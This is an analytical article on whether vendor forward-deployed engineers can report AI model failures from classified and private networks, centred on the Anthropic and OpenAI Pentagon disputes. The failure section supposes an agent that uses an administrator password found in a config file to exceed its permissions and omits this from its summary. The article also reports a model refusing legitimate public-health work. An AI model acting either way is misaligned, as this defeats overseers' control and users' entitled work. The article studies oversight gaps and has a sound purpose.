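# Embedded and security-cleared vendor engineers as a source of failure reports from sensitive AI deployments

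## What embedded vendor engineers do and why developers rely on them

A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can learn a good deal about how the model fails, because it can log prompts and answers and check them when a customer complains. It loses much of this information when a company runs the model on a private network, or when an agency runs it on a classified one, a government network that may carry secret information and is separate from the public internet. The model may then run for months without the developer receiving any data from it. AI developers also place engineers, some with security clearances, inside their customers' organisations, and these engineers may see failures that never reach the developer's logs. Whether they can make up for the missing logs depends on how much they notice and how much they are allowed to tell their employer.

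A lawsuit has produced an unusually full public account of such a gap. In early 2026 the US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025) declared Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a supply chain risk, partly on the ground that Anthropic could interfere with its models after delivery. Anthropic sued, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic cannot view the department's prompts, and it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see them. In a parallel appeal in Washington, Anthropic also denied having any visibility or "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).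 Anthropic needed to show that it lacked this access in order to win, so its word alone would not settle the matter, but the government had the opposite interest and produced no evidence against it.

The court also recorded that, outside the dispute over terms of use, Anthropic "only ever received positive feedback about Claude's performance" from its government customers. Without access to logs, Anthropic could not check this praise, which is about equally consistent with a model that seldom failed and one whose failures nobody reported to the company.

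### Where the model runs and what the developer sees

Telemetry is data that a system automatically records about its own use and errors. It may leave the customer's network or stay inside it, as Claude Gov's risk scores do. Who can read it depends mostly on where the model runs.

Developers have the widest view of how their models are used when they host the service themselves, because customers send prompts to their servers. On the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's safeguards can detect activity the company considers harmful in real time, and in some cases they intervene. Such safeguards often include monitoring classifiers, which are models that flag or block certain inputs or outputs. However, contracts can limit what the developer stores or reads, and logs record answers but not whether they were right. For example, it takes someone who knows the customer's business to recognize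 a wrong figure in a budget summary.

In a customer-controlled cloud, the model runs on rented servers managed by the customer or its contractor, so the customer decides which telemetry the developer receives. Claude Gov comes close to this pattern. The Department of War has used it since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, and Anthropic's role in deployment ends once it has supplied the model to the department or a main contractor. The department and the cloud providers test each new model before it goes into operation. Anthropic does not perform or supervise those tests. It responds to feedback and requests, so most of what it knows about the model in operation is what others choose to tell it.

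An air-gapped installation has no network connection to outside systems. Data moves in or out only by controlled transfer, such as when an authorised person carries files across on an approved disk. Even if the system records every error in detail, the developer receives none of those records until someone on the customer's side decides to release them.

How secret the work is and where the model runs are separate questions. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud deployment for classified work in which OpenAI itself runs the safety stack (the trained refusals, monitoring classifiers and other safeguards around the model). If that works as described, a developer could have fairly rich telemetry from a classified network, but it would still need people who are legally allowed to read it.

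A security clearance means that a government has found a person eligible for access to classified information up to a stated level, such as Top Secret. Companies need their own clearance, which takes time to get. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Department of War, vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. Under the need-to-know rule, even a cleared person may receive only the classified information that their official task requires. An engineer who maintains an agency's logistics tool has no right to see what the same model does for intelligence analysts elsewhere in the building, and a cleared colleague at headquarters is not automatically entitled to hear what the engineer saw.

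### The forward-deployed engineer

The people whom developers send into these settings are usually called forward-deployed engineers. They are a vendor's software engineers who work inside a customer's organisation and adapt the product to its needs. *The new hot job in AI* (Albergotti, 2025) contrasts them with ordinary software engineers, whose product goes to many companies. The wider term, embedded staff, covers all vendor employees who work inside a customer's organisation, including researchers and support staff.

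The role comes from Palantir, a US company that makes data-analysis software. Oxagile traces it to Palantir's work with intelligence agencies in the early 2000s, when the agencies had sensitive data and could not say clearly what they needed, so Palantir put engineers beside the users to find out. Oxagile is a software contractor that sells teams built on the same model, so it has a commercial interest in this account. The job title may be newer than the practice. *Forward-deployed Job Titles* (Hollands, 2026) dates the title to 2011, when Palantir renamed its solutions and integration engineers and nicknamed them "Deltas", after the army's Delta Force.

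Deltas work alongside deployment strategists, whom Palantir calls Echos. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) describes Deltas as engineers who write rough code fast, deploy it in secure environments and revise it in front of users, while Echos find the first use that matters to senior leaders and win support for it. Headquarters then generalises what the pair has built. Echos also do a lot of listening. Palantir's *Deployment Strategist, Build to Apply*, an advertisement for work with the US government, places the job in the Echo team. Another copy of the advertisement calls for a Top Secret clearance and describes the strategist going on site to learn the analysts' "critical questions and pain points". This division of labour matters to anyone who wants to hear about failures, because a Delta is more likely to see the error message, while an Echo is more likely to hear an analyst grumble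 that the tool gave a useless answer.

Neither is necessarily on site every day. In its advertisement for a forward-deployed software engineer in London, Palantir prefers candidates who can travel 25 to 50 per cent of the time, though this varies by team. An engineer on that schedule may see a given customer's system only on widely spaced visits.

AI developers have copied the role quickly. *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (Fore, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were advertising for forward-deployed engineers in September 2026. TechRadar's *Thousands of specialized engineers deployed by AWS, Anthropic* cites counts by the labour-market firm Lightcast, which found about 200 US advertisements for such jobs in 2023, about 1,200 in 2025 and 7,300 in the first nine months of 2026.

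Job advertisements do not show how many engineers are employed, and headcounts are harder to find. The newest estimate, a Barron's analysis published in Mint as *Anthropic and OpenAI race to embed engineers*, puts OpenAI and Anthropic together at about 800 forward-deployed engineers in mid-November 2026, most of them hired within the year. The estimate is rough because neither company discloses a figure, and Barron's worked from LinkedIn profiles and from the firms that the two developers had bought. It also does not show how many of the 800 hold clearances. OpenAI (2026) is a firmer source for part of the total. When OpenAI set up a separate deployment company in May with more than $4 billion of investment, it expected its purchase of Tomoro, a consulting firm, to bring in about 150 engineers and deployment specialists.

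For Google there are only hiring plans. The Decoder's *Google is hiring hundreds of engineers to help customers adopt its AI* reported the start of recruitment in May 2026. By September, Google Cloud had agreed to help train up to 1,000 engineers at the consultancy Accenture. Mint's *Google Cloud, Accenture Launch Unit to Put AI Engineers On-Site With Customers* mentions only "a small group" of Google's own engineers, for limited work with the largest customers. A Google director told Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud's $750M Partner Bet*, that the company sends partners' staff into accounts "where we are short on people". Anthropic is also training engineers from outside the company. It has committed $100 million to train 10,000 forward-deployed engineers by the end of 2027, and the first groups include engineers from Accenture, Bain, Deloitte and McKinsey.

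These plans make the workforce look larger than it is as a source of failure reports. An Accenture engineer who sees Gemini or Claude fail at a bank has duties to both Accenture and the bank, and any report to the developer has to pass through one more company. The developers have few engineers of their own relative to their number of customers. OpenAI says more than a million businesses use its products. Even if all 800 engineers in the Barron's estimate worked for OpenAI and each served a different business, they would reach fewer than one in a thousand of those businesses. They may well reach a much larger share of the biggest and most sensitive deployments, but no published figure shows how large.

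Developers rely on embedded engineers mostly for commercial reasons. Companies buy access to a model and then struggle to connect it to their data and daily work, and a developer whose engineers solve that problem becomes hard to replace. In a typical engagement, as OpenAI describes it, the engineers look for where AI would be most valuable, pick a few workflows with the customer's leaders, and then build, test and deploy systems that link the model to the customer's data, tools and controls. In doing this work, the engineers also learn about failures, potentially in detail, because someone who has built the system knows what the right answer would have looked like.

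The developers want some of this knowledge back. In IT Brew's *What it's like to work in tech's hottest new role*, Mukul Saha, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, says that a traditional solutions engineer often focuses on helping to make the sale, whereas a true forward-deployed engineer stays through to production and feeds what they learn into the core product. OpenAI's job advertisement *Platform Engineering Manager, Forward Deployed Engineering (FDE)* describes turning "raw customer signal" into software and repeatable patterns. Anthropic attributes the design of Claude Gov to direct feedback from its government customers, so at least some information leaves classified settings through people. However, all three statements concern what customers need from a product. Reports of missing features are welcome because they may lead to sales, but the same channel may not carry reports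 that a model misled an analyst.

### Three jobs behind "in the loop"

Public statements about embedded staff are often vague about what the staff are there to do. In its account of its Pentagon agreement, for example, OpenAI promises cleared engineers "helping the government, with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". That last phrase could describe three different jobs.

Embedded vendor engineers can do three jobs. The first is helping the customer by building and repairing the system and training its users. For this, the engineer needs access to the customer's tools and some of its data, and success means that the system works and the customer is content. The second is checking that the customer stays within the agreed limits on use. OpenAI has this job in mind when it cites its personnel as "additional assurance" against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The engineer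 has to see what the customer is using the model for, including uses the customer might prefer to keep private. The third is reporting model failures to the developer so that it can correct them. OpenAI comes closest to describing this job when it says its researchers will help improve systems over time. The purpose of the customer's work matters less here, but the engineer needs enough detail to reproduce the fault and the right to take that detail off the site.

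One person can hold all three jobs, but the jobs conflict, and a customer may not be able to tell which one the engineer is doing. In the Anthropic case, for example, one of the department's grounds for treating the company as a risk was that its leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active military operations. The department later said that an Anthropic executive had raised the question in a remark to another software supplier. The court could not tell from the record whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the task or the legality or morality of the use. Doubt about ability would have been ordinary concern about a possible failure. The department saw the remark as a supplier's attempt to supervise the department, and an embedded engineer who asks what a model was doing when it failed can expect the same suspicion.

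### What counts as a failure, and how one reaches the developer

Here, "failure" covers four kinds of event. The model may give a wrong output. It may cause harm by refusing a legitimate request. When it works as an agent, using software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision, it may take an unsafe action, such as deleting records or entering a system without permission. Finally, someone may use the model outside the agreed limits. This last kind is a failure of people and safeguards more than of the model, and it is probably the kind a customer least wants an outsider to describe.

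Harmful refusal is the least familiar of these, but the court order describes a case. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the general commercial version of Claude. A safeguard meant for the public obstructed the agency's work by causing the model to refuse some of its prompts. Once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission.

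The words "once Anthropic learned of the problem" are important because a developer can't act on a failure it doesn't know about. Suppose a model on an air-gapped network translates an intercepted message and drops the word "not". For the developer to learn of this through an embedded engineer, the engineer must hold the right clearance, have a need-to-know for that project and be present. Someone must also notice the error. The analyst may miss it, or may correct it by hand and never mention it. The contract and the secrecy rules must then allow the engineer to inform an employer most of whose staff have no clearance. Reviewers must also examine a description of the failure and approve its release from the protected environment, presumably without the message that triggered the failure.

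The fifth step, the fix, can also stall. The developer has to believe the report, reproduce the fault without the original text and decide that it is worth fixing. Some remedies are quick, such as changing the instructions given to the model. But a deployed Claude model is static, so Anthropic must train a new one to change the model itself. The mistranslation could then persist on the classified network until the customer has tested, approved and installed the new model.

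## Deciding where staff sit and what they can see

An engineer can report the missing "not" only if their job lets them see it, and the developer and the customer settle much of that before the engineer arrives. They choose which offices the engineer joins and whether the engineer may read users' prompts and the model's answers. They also decide, sometimes without much thought, whether the developer has a right to this access or keeps it only as long as the customer allows.

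### Sites and screens

In an organisation as large as the US military, where an engineer sits largely determines which failures they hear about. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025 to bring AI into use across the department. An engineer in that office would hear about problems from many units, but mostly second-hand. A combatant command is a headquarters that runs military operations in one region, such as the Middle East, or in one field, such as cyber operations. An engineer there would sit much closer to the people who rely on the model's answers, where the stakes can be very high. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Central Command used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification".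 However, an engineer at one command would learn little about how other commands used the same model.

The customer may also have someone else run the system. Ramasamy, who built the Anthropic team that brings Claude into national security work, told the court that a third-party contractor manages the "air-gapped" system in which Claude runs, according to AIChief, a news site. An Anthropic engineer might then work mainly with the contractor, and would get to know the platform and its faults well but work in a different building from the analysts who use it.

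Once the site is chosen, the next decision is what the engineer may see. The narrowest useful permission is to configure the software. The engineer connects databases, sets up accounts and writes the model's standing instructions, and sees crashes and error messages along the way. But a fluent wrong answer produces no error message. Harmful refusals may show up indirectly, for instance if people stop using the tool, though the engineer will have to ask them why. The engineer will probably notice an agent's unsafe action only if it breaks something.

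An engineer who is allowed to read prompts and answers will see many more failures, and the exact wording of refusals. This access also lets an outsider learn what the customer is working on, so the customer has good reason to limit it. One compromise is to let the engineer see selected sessions, or sit beside a user who decides what to show. This can produce detailed reports of failures that users have already noticed, but is much less likely to reveal the ones they missed.

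### A right of access or a courtesy

An engineer may have a desk and a view of the logs because a contract requires the customer to provide them, or only because the customer allows it. The two arrangements look the same on an ordinary day. But if no contract requires access, the customer is free to close the engineer's account after an embarrassing failure, which is when the developer most needs a report.

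Real contracts can fall in between. In July 2025 the department signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes of military AI tools. The Intercept sued for the agreements under the Freedom of Information Act. All four contain an "information sharing" provision under which the companies may receive test datasets for the department's own uses, along with "appropriate briefings" on its missions and the threats it faces. The companies in turn brief the department on how their models perform.

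This provision matters for failure reports because a developer could learn as much from a test set built from real tasks as from many incident reports. The test set would also reach people at headquarters who never visit a classified site. But the department has wide discretion over which briefings are appropriate, and receiving a dataset is different from watching the model in use. The provision gives a developer a written channel for information, but the customer still controls most of what goes into it.

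A contract can promise places for engineers, but even firm wording can't guarantee that any particular engineer gets in, because the government decides who gets a clearance and who has a need-to-know. Courts may not be much help either. When Anthropic asked the federal appeals court in Washington to suspend its exclusion from military work, the judges refused. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that they were reluctant to take on "judicial management of how, and through whom" the department obtains AI during a war. That ruling concerned a whole company, but judges would probably also hesitate to restore an individual engineer's access.

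This leaves the developer with the option of ending the contract, which OpenAI said it could do if the government broke the terms. Threatening this is a crude way to protect engineers' access, because ending the contract would also remove the engineers and leave the developer knowing even less.

The customer can end an engineer's access, but so can a contractor that runs the platform, by changing who may log in, and the developer, by recalling the engineer to a better-paying project. A developer negotiating a placement might therefore get more from a modest term, such as requiring the customer to give notice whenever it narrows what the engineer can see, than from a sweeping one. The developer would then at least know whether a month with few reports meant few failures or reduced access.

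### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

OpenAI's 2026 agreement shows how much an outsider can learn about these arrangements. OpenAI described the deal on 28 February, a day after reaching it. The deal included the company's own safety stack and its cleared engineers and researchers. OpenAI also promised to deploy its models only in the cloud, never on edge devices (hardware in the field, such as a drone). It said it could run and update its own classifiers to "independently verify" that nobody crossed its three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

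Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* pointed out that a cloud deployment is easier to control or cut off if something goes wrong. It could also help the researchers, because the system can keep its logs in one place, where a cleared person could read them without visiting every command. However, OpenAI did not say that its researchers may read prompts. Being "in the loop" could mean reviewing flagged conversations every morning or joining a monthly call.

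OpenAI also published some of the contract's wording, which allows the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes" and sets conditions on weapons, surveillance and law enforcement. None of the published wording mentions engineers, researchers or access to prompts. In an update on 2 March, OpenAI said the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use its services without a new agreement. Under the current agreement, OpenAI's engineers therefore have no deployment to support or observe at those agencies.

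Under an amended contract dated 27 February, which The Intercept obtained, OpenAI will embed engineers within the military to help government employees install and use the system. These engineers "can be deployed to warfighting support settings", which include combatant commands, the parts of those commands that belong to the individual services, and theatre components, which support operations in a particular region. OpenAI's claim about engineers therefore has a basis in the contract, and the engineers could work very close to military operations.

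The clause is weaker as a source of failure reports. "Can be deployed" permits placements but doesn't guarantee OpenAI one at any given command, and the stated purpose is to help the customer. An engineer who spends weeks teaching a planning team to use the model will probably see many prompts over people's shoulders, but only as a courtesy from the customer unless another part of the contract covers this.

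A section of the 27 February amendment headed "System Oversight" may well cover whether anyone from OpenAI has a right to see how the military uses the model, but the government redacted all of it before release. The section might give OpenAI's researchers the right to read logs, or it might reserve oversight entirely for the department. The heading does show that the two sides put something about oversight in writing, which OpenAI's own post did not show.

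The terms may also have been unfinished when OpenAI announced them. In early March, Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's US national security policy, said that the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* reports her remark and adds that open questions, including the technical safety mechanisms and specific deployment scenarios, were to be settled during a three-month implementation period. OpenAI's post of 28 February is therefore better evidence of what the company intended than of what its staff could later see.

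Of the papers released for OpenAI, Google and xAI, only OpenAI's contain a "System Oversight" section, and only OpenAI's include a classified-network contract. The government had not yet produced the equivalent contracts for the other companies when The Intercept published, so the Google and xAI papers concern earlier prototype work. A company building prototypes may have had little need for an oversight section that it would want on a classified network. Until the government releases those contracts, the missing section is very weak evidence of what Google and xAI agreed to.

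A contract released to the public can turn out to be the wrong version. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a released version that required OpenAI to deliver "Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept had requested only signed contracts, and nothing on the released papers marked them as drafts. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The lawyer eventually said it was not the final version and the correct document would follow, but gave no date. OpenAI says it rejected the wording, and the Pentagon says the phrase appears in none of its active contracts with the company.

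The disputed phrase appears under the heading "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". The same heading appears in the 27 February amendment, where the government has redacted the text beneath it. Someone from OpenAI who tests and refines a model on national security problems has a work-related reason to study its mistakes, and perhaps the need-to-know to do so. If the final contract gives OpenAI's embedded staff that task, it would probably do more for failure reporting than the clause about helping users.

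It is also unclear how much anyone could learn from reading the prompts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised a version of this problem in a leaked memo to his staff. He wrote that safeguards like OpenAI's were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use, according to The Decoder. He argued that a model cannot determine whether a human will review its answer, whether the data it is analysing comes from Americans, or whether customers gave the data with consent or someone bought it "in sketchier ways". A user can often get past a refusal by misdescribing the data.

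Amodei was attacking a rival that had just won the business his company had lost, and he later apologised for the memo's tone (Fortune, 2026). His argument still seems sound, and it applies to people as well as models. A researcher who reads only the log sees the same text the model saw and has the same trouble telling where the data came from, whereas an engineer in the room can ask the analyst. Seating engineers near users may therefore help more than complete logs in catching use outside the agreed limits.

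Palantir, the contractor in the middle, had offered both developers a classifier that would supposedly block certain uses. In the same memo, Amodei accused Palantir of assuming that Anthropic's problem was unhappy employees, and of offering something to placate them or to make what was happening "invisible to them". This is one side's reading of a sales offer, and OpenAI is reportedly not working with Palantir on its military contract. But the worry is reasonable, because whoever runs the platform can limit what the developer's staff see. A safeguard that sends no reports to the developer could reassure those staff even though they learn nothing from it.

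### Anthropic's engineers and its court filings

Accounts of Anthropic's classified work seem to contradict each other. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), described the arrangement in early March 2026, relying partly on private sources who, he warned, could be mistaken or lying about some details. He wrote that Claude Gov had external classifiers that could refuse requests or flag them for later analysis, and that Anthropic's forward-deployed engineers helped set up the system and "were able to monitor queries". He did not know whether the contract guaranteed this or the department just permitted it.

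Seven weeks later, Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) gave the Washington appeals court a very different account. It said the company cannot see a deployed model, cannot operate or read any classifiers that run alongside it, and can influence the model's behavior only before deployment.

The accounts conflict about the classifiers, and the filings are more credible. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Claude Gov's monitoring safeguard cannot intervene or affect the model's behaviour. The government had a strong reason to dispute this, because a classifier that could block a soldier's request would have supported its claim that Anthropic could interfere with operations. Mowshowitz's sources therefore seem to have been wrong about the classifiers, at least in the department's own deployment, which makes their claim about engineers somewhat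 less reliable too.

The claim about engineers could still be true. The government had raised the subject itself, apparently in a declaration by Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic. The declaration listed ways the company could still affect its models after delivery, and "cleared Anthropic engineers" seem to have been among them. Anthropic replied that only the department could give such engineers access to a deployed model, and that they would work solely for the department, under its oversight. The reply is hypothetical, so it does not show whether any engineer had such access or what they could read.

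It does, however, separate what the engineer can see from what the company can see. Both accounts would be true if an Anthropic employee sat in a secure room and read prompts on the department's behalf while Anthropic's offices in San Francisco received nothing.

They could also be true at different times or in different places. Engineers who help set up a system may read test queries for weeks and then have no view of the system once real work begins. The brief also covers only the department's existing arrangements. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) mentions deployments at the National Laboratories and other national security agencies, where the rules may differ. Mowshowitz's sources might have been describing one of these.

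The timing of each account may have shaped its emphasis. In early March, OpenAI was presenting its cleared engineers and safety stack as an improvement on what Anthropic had, so Anthropic's sympathisers had a reason to point out that it already had both. By late April, Anthropic had to convince judges that it could not interfere with a deployed model, so its lawyers had a reason to make the engineers sound unimportant. Allowing for these motives, it is most likely that the department let some engineers see some queries and that Anthropic had no right to what they saw.

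Anthropic may have wanted something firmer. According to Mowshowitz, assurances about its engineers and its safety stack were among the terms under negotiation when the talks collapsed, which would make sense if the company was trying to turn a courtesy into a right. The department proposed a clause under which it would monitor the system itself and could override or disable it "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers objected that those two words were an escape hatch. Even without them, the clause would have left the monitoring to the customer.

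The department came to regard a supplier's access as a danger in itself. In its first response to Anthropic's lawsuits, it warned that giving the company access to the department's "technical and operational warfighting infrastructure" would bring "unacceptable risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. A developer needs people close to the work to learn about failures, but the closer they get, the easier it is for a suspicious customer to describe them as a threat.

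When the relationship broke down, the department issued a memorandum on 6 March telling all its components to stop using Anthropic's products and giving them 180 days to remove the company from approved lists. It also cancelled the $200 million agreement. Better-drafted access terms for engineers would have made little difference by then, because the engineers would soon have had no deployment to observe.

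Anthropic has had mixed results in court. The department had designated it a supply chain risk under two statutes, so the company had to bring two cases. On 27 August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic kept a back door into deployed models. It also conceded that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model.

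In the other case, the Washington appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation and scheduled arguments for 19 May. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists that case as ongoing. Neither case can put Anthropic's engineers back on a classified site, because Anthropic accepts that the department may choose its own suppliers.

### The enquiry about the Maduro raid

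The Anthropic executive made the disputed remark to a supplier, reportedly Palantir. The executive is said to have asked whether the military had used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. The department took the remark as meddling, but Anthropic maintained, in the statement Amodei issued on 26 February, that it had "never raised objections to particular military operations". Mowshowitz goes further and writes that the company had no problem with the raid.

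These accounts are compatible, since a person can ask whether a model was used without objecting to the answer. If the enquiry took place as reported, it also suggests that Anthropic's engineers were not watching classified queries and reporting back. If they had been, the company would have had less need to ask a business partner. Amodei later gave a similar impression. According to The Intercept, when Bloomberg News asked him whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war with Iran, he replied that he did not know.

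In either episode, an engineer could have seen the queries and kept quiet because secrecy rules required it. But whatever Anthropic's people on site could see does not seem to have reached the company's leaders, even on the simple question of whether anyone had used the model.

A developer could avoid some of this trouble by agreeing with the customer in advance on how to ask questions. If the contract provided for a technical review after major operations, with a named official to receive questions, an engineer could ask how the model had performed as a matter of routine, without seeming to protest against the operation. The customer could still refuse to answer.

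### When the cleared person cannot judge what they see

Good access is little use to someone who cannot interpret what it shows. The clearest example comes from cloud computing rather than AI. In *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* (2025), Renee Dudley of the US investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. The engineers could not work on the systems directly, so Microsoft relied on "digital escorts", cleared workers in the United States. An engineer described a job, such as a firewall update, and the escort entered the engineer's commands into the government's system.

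Microsoft relied on the escorts to guard against sabotage. They were authorized to see the work and saw every command they entered, but many could not tell what the commands did. Some were former military personnel with little coding experience, and the pay could be close to minimum wage. The people with the skill to judge the commands were on the other side of the world. Escorts told ProPublica that they had to trust the engineers because they had no real way to check whether a command was harmful.

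Microsoft replied that its staff and contractors followed the government's rules, that escorts were trained to protect sensitive data, and that its workers abroad had no direct access to customers' data or systems. Within days of the article, it announced that engineers in China would no longer support the department's cloud. Pete Hegseth, then Secretary of Defense, ordered a review, and the department later barred its cloud suppliers from using staff in China on its systems. These changes restricted where engineers could work but would not, on their own, have made escorts better at understanding a command.

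AI developers could easily end up with a similar arrangement. Clearances take a long time to obtain, so a developer in a hurry may recruit people who already hold one and teach them about the model afterwards. Or a cleared technician on site may relay questions and instructions for an uncleared specialist at headquarters. The escorts struggled with code, which a trained colleague could have checked line by line. A language model's wrong answer is often harder to spot because it can be well written and plausible, and judging it may take knowledge of both the model and the customer's subject.

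A developer can test fairly easily whether its own people have this problem. Before sending someone to a classified site, it could show them a mix of good answers and known failures, based on harmless data from similar work, and count how many failures they recognise.

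## Noticing and recording failures on site

Even a skilled engineer with full access to the system will notice some failures within minutes and others never, depending mostly on whether the failure interrupts anyone's work. Users complain when a crash stops them, but they can carry on after a wrong answer that reads well.

### Failures that interrupt the work

Vinoo Ganesh, who worked on Palantir's field deployments and is now at Kepler, recalls a crash that would have been hard to miss in *How Forward Deployed Engineering is done at Kepler* (Ganesh, 2026). Palantir had designed a storage system for a large financial institution that filed transactions in ten-minute windows. The system read a blank date as 1 January 1970, so an incomplete record made it try to create a window for every ten minutes between then and 2013. By his recollection, this came to 2.3 million windows, and the system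 needed 14 terabytes of memory just to start. AI models run on similar ordinary software, which can crash for equally mundane reasons.

Broken integrations are usually obvious too. Ganesh describes a logistics organisation where the sales team called a buyer a "customer", operations said "client", finance said "billing entity" and the developers said "org ID". Data pipelines broke where information passed between teams' systems. A language model in the same position might instead treat a client and a billing entity as the same thing, and answer confidently even when they are different. Adding AI to a system can therefore hide failures that would otherwise be obvious.

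Users notice when a model refuses a request, as staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did when Claude refused some of their prompts. But an embedded engineer may not hear about the refusal, because users often reword a request until it works and then have no particular reason to mention the first attempt. Someone must also decide whether the refusal was a mistake, which requires some knowledge of the user's job.

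### Failures that let the work continue

The translation that drops the word "not" is a plausible wrong answer. The engineer and the analyst both see a clean English sentence. Catching the error requires comparing the translation with the ground truth, an independently established right answer, and here only someone who can read the original can do that. Even if a translator checks 50 messages at random and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent.

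Subtle bias is harder to find because each decision may look reasonable on its own. Suppose an agency uses a model to sort tips from the public, and the model marks 12 per cent of the tips written in one dialect as urgent but only 9 per cent of equally serious tips in another. By the usual statistical standards, someone would need to compare about 1,600 tips from each group to have a good chance of distinguishing this gap from chance variation. A simpler test is to submit the same tip twice, changing only the dialect. An engineer could do this in an afternoon, but only with permission to experiment on the customer's system.

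An agent that exceeds its instructions may even please its user. For example, a clerk might ask an agent to remove duplicate entries from a supply database. The clerk's account lacks the necessary permission, so the agent finds an administrator's password in a configuration file and uses it. The duplicates disappear and the clerk is satisfied. The engineer can discover what happened only by comparing a log of the agent's actions with the instructions it received. The agent's own summary is not enough, because it may not mention the password.

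Some of these failures surface eventually, for example when a truck goes to the wrong depot. By then the damage may be hard to trace back to the model. An engineer who relies on complaints will therefore report mostly crashes, broken connections and some refusals, and the developer could easily mistake these reports for a description of how its model fails.

### What engineers learn by being there

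Research on factories shows in unusual detail what being on site adds. In *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations*, Tyre and von Hippel (1997) studied two machines that a large electronics manufacturer had developed in its own laboratories and installed in its factories. One inspected the solder paste on circuit boards and the other placed components on them. The researchers collected 27 problems that users had noticed after installation. They interviewed the technician who ran each machine and the engineer responsible for its design, first separately and then together, and checked these accounts against logbooks and plant records where they could.

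The engineer could understand the problem without seeing it in only 2 of the 27 cases. One engineer complained that all an operator sees is "it's not placing right", which hundreds of technical faults could cause. But the users were not careless in their descriptions. The operator was watching for errors of a thousandth of an inch and considered this a precise statement.

In one case, components were drifting out of position, and the engineer concluded over the telephone that the users must be programming the machine incorrectly. They assured him they were not. When he finally went to the plant, he immediately noticed two loose screws on the camera head. Anyone there could have seen the screws, but it took someone who knew the design to realise they mattered. He could not have asked about them by telephone because he did not yet know they were relevant.

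A single visit was often not enough. The engineers moved their work between plant and laboratory 61 times, or 2.3 times per problem, and each move took two to three hours of driving. In 87 per cent of these visits, they went mainly to watch the equipment or run tests rather than to talk to the people there. The plant had the machine in normal use, while the laboratory had microscopes and other specialised instruments. One engineer moved back and forth seven times before she traced a drifting axis to a worn coupling in the plant, which she thought to examine only after seeing the laboratory results.

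*How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995), a companion paper on the same 27 problems, explains why the designers had not foreseen them. Twenty-two of the problems surprised both users and developers. In 10 of these, the developers had the relevant information but did not see its importance. In 5, they lacked information that the users could easily have supplied. For example, the placing machine's camera worked in the laboratory, where the sample boards were all green, but failed on the factory's light yellow boards. The factory's staff knew that colours varied, but nobody had asked them. In the other 7, the relevant information arose only after installation, usually because users had learned to want something different from the machine.

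How well this carries over to AI depends on whether the evidence can leave the site. An engineer had to visit the plant to see the loose screws, but anyone can copy a prompt exactly. If a commercial customer shares complete logs, a specialist at headquarters can probably diagnose many failures without a visit, and 2 in 27 would be far too pessimistic. Text on a classified network has to stay there, so an AI engineer is worse off than the machine's designer, who could at least take the worn coupling back to the laboratory. Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so a failure, unlike a worn coupling, may be gone the next day.

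The factory research is limited evidence about AI. Both machines came from one company, whose engineers could talk openly to its users. The users had also noticed all 27 problems, so the two papers show how being on site helps engineers explain known failures, but not how many hidden ones they would find.

Ganesh gives a software example that partly fills this gap. An engineer who checked data quality for a customer opposed a change of file format for about a year, despite repeated explanations of its benefits. When the team visited her, they saw that she opened files on her own computer and inspected the data by eye. The new format had no viewer that would let her do this, so the team built one that night. This kind of observation is useful for failure reporting because an embedded engineer who watches how analysts check a model's answers can work out which errors they would miss, even before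 seeing one.

Most of the mismatches that already existed between the factory machines and their surroundings were discovered within a month of installation. A developer with few cleared engineers might therefore place them on site for the first weeks and send them back whenever the model or its inputs change. This would work for failures that interrupt users, but silent failures would not necessarily appear early, so someone would need to keep testing for them.

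### Why people fix failures and say nothing

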